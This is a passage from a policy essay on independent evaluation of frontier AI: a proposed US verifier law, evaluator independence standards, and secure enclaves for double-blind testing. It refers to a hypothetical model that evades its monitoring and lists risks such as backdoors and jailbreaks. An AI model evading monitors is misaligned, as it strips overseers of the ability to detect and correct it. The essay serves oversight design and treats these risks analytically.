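The verifier would send its full report to the developer and to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security at the same time. The developer couldn't edit the government's copy. Within 30 days, the developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted version of the report. It could redact only what was reasonably necessary to protect trade secrets, security, privacy or public safety. The bill would exempt the material held by the government from freedom of information requests.

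The Under Secretary, the US Attorney General or a participating state attorney general could challenge a redaction by requesting a review. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act expressly provides for such challenges. The Under Secretary would then have 30 days to decide whether the redaction was proper, and could read the original text. Journalists, rival researchers and the verifier couldn't start a review.

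If the evaluator in the hypothetical case worked for a licensed verifier, the evaluator could include the training step in the report to the Under Secretary without the developer's consent. If the verifier decided that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final order would last 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it.

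The threshold is high, though. A catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. A model that disables its monitoring might pose such a risk, but reasonable evaluators could disagree. If the risk fell below the threshold, the verifier would still report the problem and recommend a fix, but the 72-hour deadline would not apply.

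The public would learn that the model evaded monitoring and that the developer had redacted the explanation as a trade secret. The bill has no procedure for warning other developers that use a similar training step. The Under Secretary would know about the step and could look for it elsewhere, but officials might fear revealing one company's secret to its competitors. A law could let the government issue a general warning about a type of training without naming the company or giving the details needed to copy it.

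The bill gives verifiers immunity from claims over harm that results from a catastrophic risk in a model they assessed, unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. This would stop most lawsuits by victims of an attack, but it doesn't clearly stop a developer from suing over the disclosure of a trade secret. A verifier who sends the training step to the Under Secretary is doing what the bill requires, so such a suit would probably fail, though an express protection would be safer.

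Licensed verifiers would have a reason to report problems. The government could revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended a suitable fix. Private evaluators today may lose future access if they are too critical. A licensed verifier could instead lose its whole business for failing to report inadequate safeguards, although the developer would still choose which verifier to hire.

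The FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower section, although a June draft of a broader bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), included whistleblower protections. The FRONTIER Act's omission could make verifiers less effective, because an engineer who fears losing their job may not tell a verifier that the official records are wrong. Members of the public could report serious incidents to the Under Secretary in confidence, but the act would give them no new immunity and wouldn't require anyone to read their reports.

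The bill would also stop states from requiring developers to publish safety information, undergo audits or report incidents. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says this is aimed at laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The bill's list covers disclosures by developers but not by their employees, so SB 53's protection against retaliation might survive, though a court would probably have to decide.

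### The AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions

Evaluators have also tried to improve their contracts without waiting for Congress. On September 18, 2026, more than 100 people signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and many people who run or work for evaluation organisations. The letter asks every frontier developer to accept five conditions:

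1. Evaluators are independent and have full editorial control. Developers don't own them, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on the findings.
2. Developers admit several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings, evidence and contract terms, and can speak freely to the company's board. Confidentiality agreements have a limited scope.
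4. Developers don't retaliate against evaluators for reasonable methods or unflattering conclusions. Evaluators have reasonable protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding they can rely on.
5. Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

The letter accepts some redactions, but only through a "time-limited" process that protects critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. This is much narrower than OpenAI's right to ask Transluce to remove any non-public information. It isn't clear whether "time-limited" means that the developer must decide quickly or that the redaction eventually expires.

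In the hypothetical case, the evaluator could tell the board everything and publish the model's behaviour, but the developer could probably redact the training step as a critical secret. Other developers would get the full explanation if the redaction expired after a year, but might never get it if only the developer's decision had a deadline. A developer would be much less willing to accept an expiry date, because publication would end the secret permanently.

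The conditions have no legal force unless a developer puts them in a contract. A promise not to retaliate would also be hard to enforce against a company that chose a different evaluator next time.

The letter cites a longer standard, AEF-1, as one way to put such conditions into practice. METR used it for the Frontier Risk Report, and Transluce and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio have also adopted it. AEF-1 includes a checklist on which evaluators report their independence, conflicts of interest and working conditions.

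### Criticism of AEF-1

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the standard makes evaluators look more independent than they are. An earlier post had criticised the Forum's members for their ties to the AI industry through donors and staff. People involved in the project responded by pointing to AEF-1, and the second post criticises its conflict-of-interest rules in detail.

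One checklist question is whether any evaluation staff "simultaneously work" for the developer or a direct competitor. Someone who left the developer last month or is negotiating for a job there can answer no. Bak-Coleman reports that METR's assessment of Anthropic included an evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic, and that the team still answered no. Scientific journals usually ask about the recent past as well. *PNAS*, for example, treats a competing interest as relevant if it existed within the 48 months before submission.

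AEF-1 also bars the developer from controlling the evaluator, but doesn't expressly forbid control by a competitor. Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, which is assessing OpenAI and received an investment from Anthropic in 2025. The standard would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the investment doesn't prove Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, but readers of a report on OpenAI would want to know about it.

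Bak-Coleman also raises objections about evaluators' relatives and friends, and about donors with undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The most serious objection is that the standard can't stop a developer from using future access as leverage. METR has admitted that its relationships with developers affected some of its judgement calls, so this objection doesn't depend on reading the checklist suspiciously.

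AEF-1 does have a general rule that evaluators must clearly disclose relevant conflicts of interest, which should cover a pending job offer even if no specific question does. Bak-Coleman's source for the job discussions is METR's own section on process and disclosures, so the evaluators appear to have revealed the conflict despite the narrow question.

Asking for more disclosure would exclude nobody, unlike banning everyone with recent industry experience. The Forum could add questions about the previous four years, pending job offers and investments by competitors, and require anyone negotiating with a developer to leave the team assessing it. These changes would cost little and would not require developers to reveal secrets. They would matter a great deal in the hypothetical case, where readers can't see the training step and must rely on the evaluator's judgment of how dangerous it is.

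## Technical ways to inspect a model without exposing it

Technical controls can limit what a hacker would find on an evaluator's computers, which matters because a confidentiality agreement can't stop a hacker. Some of these controls let an evaluator test a model, or measure what happens inside it, without holding a copy of the weights.

### The risks of letting evaluators in

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, published a survey of these risks in May 2026. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on three workshops and advice from individual experts, 39 people in all. Google supported the project and has an interest in how much access people expect developers to give.

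The report sorts the risks into seven categories:

- theft of the model, by copying the weights or by distillation
- reconstruction of its abilities by someone who learns how the developer trained it
- manipulation of the model, such as adding a backdoor
- jailbreaks and other ways around the safeguards
- accidental exposure of sensitive information
- theft of an evaluator's login details
- access that stays open after the evaluation ends

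A matrix rates these risks as low, medium or high for each type of access. The summary lists six types, but the matrix has eight rows because it makes finer distinctions, such as between reading a model's internals and changing them. Even sending queries is rated medium for theft, because of distillation, and high for jailbreaks. Reading internals is rated high for both theft and accidental exposure, and changing them is rated high for manipulation.

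The ratings are expert judgements that Hurel and colleagues call indicative. Few of their examples involve evaluators. The closest example is from February 2023, when Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers and the full weights ended up on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. If the researchers had used the model on Meta's servers, they would have had no file to leak.

Many of the report's recommended controls are ordinary. For instance, a developer can keep access from outlasting the evaluation by making logins expire automatically, writing an end date into the contract and going through a checklist when the evaluators leave. To protect the weights, the report recommends environments that block exports, along with secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a computer that even its operator can't look into.

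### Evaluators have secrets too

Evaluators often want to hide their tests from the developer. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne define the resulting conflict using sets. Let P_M be the information that the model's owner wants to hide and R_E the information that the evaluator needs from the owner. P_E and R_M are the same things the other way round. A mutual privacy problem exists when both overlaps contain something:

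P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

An evaluator looking for a hidden objective needs to see the model's internal activity, which the developer wants to keep secret. The developer also wants to check that the evaluator isn't using that access to copy the model, but watching every query would reveal the test to the developer.

Evaluators have good reasons to keep their tests secret. If test questions get into a model's training data, even by accident, a high score may show only that the model was trained on the answers. Questions about weapons or hacking can also be dangerous in themselves. And a developer that knows the test can train its model to pass it. Volkswagen did something similar with car software that detected official emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. An AI developer wouldn't need such signs, because it usually runs the servers and knows when a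 test is taking place.

Evaluators who use a developer's ordinary interface have to send the developer their questions. The developer may promise not to keep them, but evaluators can't check whether it has. The makers of the ARC-AGI benchmark therefore tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back their fully private set.

Hiding the test from the developer can limit what auditors find, though. After an early audit by the group now called METR, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known more about their approach. Secrecy is probably most useful when an evaluator wants to reuse a fixed set of questions, and least useful in an open-ended investigation.

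### Running a test inside an enclave

Confidential computing can protect both sides' secrets at once. The evaluator's questions and the developer's weights meet inside an enclave, whose memory the chip encrypts. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe the procedure:

1. The developer prepares the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator prepares the questions and the code that scores the answers.
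2. One of them rents an enclave, for example from a cloud company. Whoever rents it can switch it off but gets no other special power over it.
3. As the enclave starts, it computes a hash of each layer of its software, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. The chip signs a report of these hashes with a key that comes from secret numbers built into it at the factory.
4. Each party checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the software it expects. The report also includes a number that the party has just supplied, so nobody can pass off an old report as new.
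5. Both parties upload their material through encrypted connections. They can black out secret parts of their code if a tool confirms that those parts use only approved operations, none of which can send data out.
6. Each party reads what it can of the other's code and approves it. Nothing runs until both have approved.
7. The enclave runs the test and sends the results to one or both parties, as they agreed beforehand.

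The signed report in step 3 proves which software is running by giving its hash, but the hash is of little use unless outsiders know what software it stands for. Ideally, anyone can rebuild the software from public source code and get the same hash. Both parties also have to trust the chip's manufacturer. If the system works as designed, the cloud company could read the data only by colluding with the manufacturer.

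In 2024, the British institute and Anthropic ran an early trial with OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes the software for these evaluations. They tested GPT-2, an old public model, on public biology questions, so the trial involved no real secrets. According to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025), the evaluation took under two hours once everything was in the enclave. The evaluators could see the model's architecture, which a developer would want to hide in a real test.

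The first test in which both sides kept secrets came in August 2026, according to Google DeepMind's *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller commercial models, running on a single Nvidia H100 chip. The auditing organisation AVERI tested it with unused questions from the AILuminate safety benchmark on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test on content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google could not see the prompts or responses.

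The evaluators had to trust Google more than the design intends, because Google owned the model, ran the cloud and operated the service that signed and verified the enclave's report. Some of its code was also proprietary, and AVERI could not inspect all of it because rewriting it with open-source parts would have taken too much work. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Trask and colleagues, many of whom work at Google, discuss these weaknesses and plan to revisit them.

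The pilot also added more protection for the evaluators' secrets than for Google's. An ordinary interface already hides the weights from an evaluator who only reads answers, so the new protection was that Google couldn't see the questions. Enclaves would protect a developer's trade secrets much more if they let evaluators look inside a model that they could otherwise test only from outside.

### Looking inside the model

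*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), proposes a "glass-box" design for this. It aims to give evaluators de facto white-box access, without a copy of the parameters. The design has three parts:

- an enclave, which holds the model
- a standard interface, through which the evaluator can request measurements of the model's internal activity but not the raw weights
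- a controlled exit, which limits what the evaluator can take away

The paper describes three ways to set this up, which differ in whom each party has to trust. It describes the enclave technology as ready for use, but the interface is still a design and has yet to be built and tested.

Limiting the size of the results an evaluator can take out protects weights well because they are so large. A model with 744 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 744 gigabytes. If an evaluator can take out at most 100 megabytes per evaluation, copying the weights would take at least 7,440 evaluations. But the same limit would not protect small secrets. An evaluator who records a model's internal activity can probably tell how many layers it has and how wide they are, and those numbers take up only a few bytes.

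Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has tried a related design on a model of that size. It ran GLM-5.1, a Chinese model with public weights, on eight Nvidia H200 chips and used a British government tool to record the model's internal activity. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) report the results in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*. Their company, Tinfoil, sells the platform that Pour Demain used. The table compares their figures for GLM with figures for two smaller models, which come from the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026).

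| Model | Task | Slowdown from confidential computing |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | Answering prompts | Under 7% |
| Llama, 70 billion parameters | Answering prompts | Near zero |
| GLM-5.1, about 744 billion parameters | Answering prompts | 6.7% |
| GLM-5.1, about 744 billion parameters | Answering prompts while recording internal activity | 33.4% |

Confidential computing mainly slows the traffic between a computer's main processor and its AI chips, because the machine has to encrypt it. Normally the AI chips need few instructions from the processor, because they can replay a recorded list of operations for each new token. The inspection tool has to copy data out after each layer, so this replay has to be turned off and the processor has to send every instruction separately, which adds to the traffic the machine must encrypt.

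Turning off the recording slows a model considerably even without encryption. McCann-Sayles and Verma list timings, apparently for a different model, in which a task took 0.445 seconds normally, 1.567 with the inspection tool and 2.168 with both the tool and confidential computing. The tool accounts for most of the delay. They think a better tool could avoid some of it by slowing down only the layers the evaluator wants to see. For ordinary use, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) found that tuning removed most of the slowdown from confidential computing on Nvidia's newer chips.

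Size is a bigger obstacle than speed. Enclaves are not yet practical for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers. Such a model has to run across many machines, and both the machines and the connections between them need protection.

Enclaves can also fail. They give limited protection against a skilled attacker with physical access to the machine, and some designs dropped that protection to run faster. Mistakes in the surrounding software can create further weaknesses. When the security firm Trail of Bits audited an enclave system that WhatsApp built for private AI features, it found 28 issues, eight of them serious enough that attackers might have bypassed the privacy protections. *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French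 cybersecurity agency ANSSI, says that the technology has vulnerabilities and lacks security certification but still adds a significant layer of defence.

### Enclaves, interfaces and site visits

A developer can also protect its secrets by supervising evaluators in its offices or by giving them a restricted interface to a model on its own servers. It can expand access in stages, starting with the model's answers and adding next-word probabilities or internal activity as the evaluation requires.

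| | Supervised work on site | Restricted interface | Enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the evaluator could leak | Anything they remember or write down | Whatever the interface returns | The agreed results |
| What the developer sees of the test | Potentially everything | Every query | Only the code and results it is allowed to see |
| Main cost | Staff time, office space and vetting | Building and monitoring the interface | Legal agreements, code review and slower runs |
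| What the evaluator can inspect | Documents, staff and training records, and possibly the model's internals | Whatever the developer has built in | Calculations that both sides approved |

An enclave exposes the least but is also the least flexible. Trask and colleagues found that legal and code reviews now delay these evaluations more than computing does. If both sides have to approve every change to the code, an evaluator who notices something odd can't investigate it without first getting approval. METR's investigators got much of their data on the Hugging Face attack through follow-up requests to OpenAI, which would be difficult under such rules.

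Enclaves also suit questions about the model better than questions about the company. An evaluator can't use one to interview an engineer or find out whether anyone responds to safety alerts at night. Site visits are better for that, and a plain interface is enough for a discrimination test. I would therefore use enclaves only for tests whose questions must stay secret and for measuring the internals of a closed model.

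*Auditor in a box* describes a prototype in which an open-source language model runs inside an enclave and carries out commands on private data, such as documents, after both parties have agreed to the commands. An evaluator could use it to ask whether a developer's training records mention a certain problem, without reading the records. But the model could misread the records, and the evaluator couldn't check its answer.

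### Whether it is the right model

An enclave can show that a test ran on a particular set of weights, but not that customers use the same ones. A developer could submit a cautious version for testing and sell a more helpful one. It could also submit its public model and keep a more dangerous one for internal use, which the enclave could not detect because that model was never loaded onto it.

Secure enclaves can help show that a developer's public service runs the same weights that were tested, if the developer also runs the service in an enclave. The enclave used for testing could publish the hash of the weights, and customers' software could check that the service runs weights with the same hash. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a prototype that publishes signed test results in a public registry for this purpose. Anthropic has committed to building a prototype that would link a model's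 answers to a specific set of weights.

The AViD report describes two other methods. A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a computation was done correctly, without revealing the secret data behind it. Such proofs have historically taken many orders of magnitude longer than the computation itself, though the gap has narrowed in the past two years. In the second method, a checker reruns a sample of queries on the tested weights and compares the answers. This is difficult because AI chips may add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different results.

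These methods identify the weights, but a model's behaviour also depends on its system prompt, its filters and the tools it can use. An evaluator would have to check those too, and recheck them whenever they changed.

Solving the second problem requires a rule about which models a developer must submit, and hardware could help enforce it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that special devices could prove that a developer had run certain automated tests at regular intervals during training. That would make a dangerous internal model harder to hide, but only if the developer trained it on chips with those devices.

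### Who gets the results

The parties choose who receives the results before the test runs, so they could have the enclave send the results to the evaluator, the developer and a regulator at the same time. The developer could not then edit the others' copies. The parties could also agree in advance to publish a score automatically, even if it turned out to be embarrassing.

But the developer has to agree to those terms. If it expects a bad score, it can refuse to approve the code or, if it is renting the enclave, switch it off. It can also accept the technical arrangement but insist on a contract that lets it redact the report. Using an enclave doesn't give the evaluator a right to publish the results, though it does make some redactions harder to defend, because a result that both sides approved for release in advance is unlikely to contain a trade secret.

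### Enclaves as reasonable measures

No court appears to have ruled on whether an enclave counts towards the reasonable measures trade secret law requires, but it probably does. Courts already give owners credit for encryption and limits on access, and *AI Security Priorities* recommends confidential computing to protect weights and training code from theft while a system is using them. A developer could also show a jury that it had followed a published list of controls, such as RUSI's.

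Posner's cost-benefit test would often favour using an enclave. Suppose an evaluation of a model's internals needs $200,000 of computing, and confidential computing makes it take a third longer, adding about $67,000. If the weights are worth $1 billion, the extra computing pays for itself if it lowers the chance of losing them by at least about 1 in 15,000. Engineering and code review would add to the cost, perhaps by a lot for the first evaluation, but the developer could reuse much of that work.

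The developer would still need a confidentiality agreement, because secure servers alone were not enough to sustain the trade secret claim in *Turret Labs*, and because an evaluator may learn part of a model's architecture from the measurements.

Over time, enclaves could also raise the standard of security that courts expect. Emailing weights to an evaluator would already look careless. If most of a developer's competitors used enclaves, giving an evaluator access to the weights on an ordinary server might look careless too. A whitepaper by Anthropic explains how the same technology can protect a model's weights and architecture while the model serves customers. A developer that had built such a system for its own business would find it hard to argue that evaluators could not safely run tests on the weights, though it could still object to showing anyone its training records.
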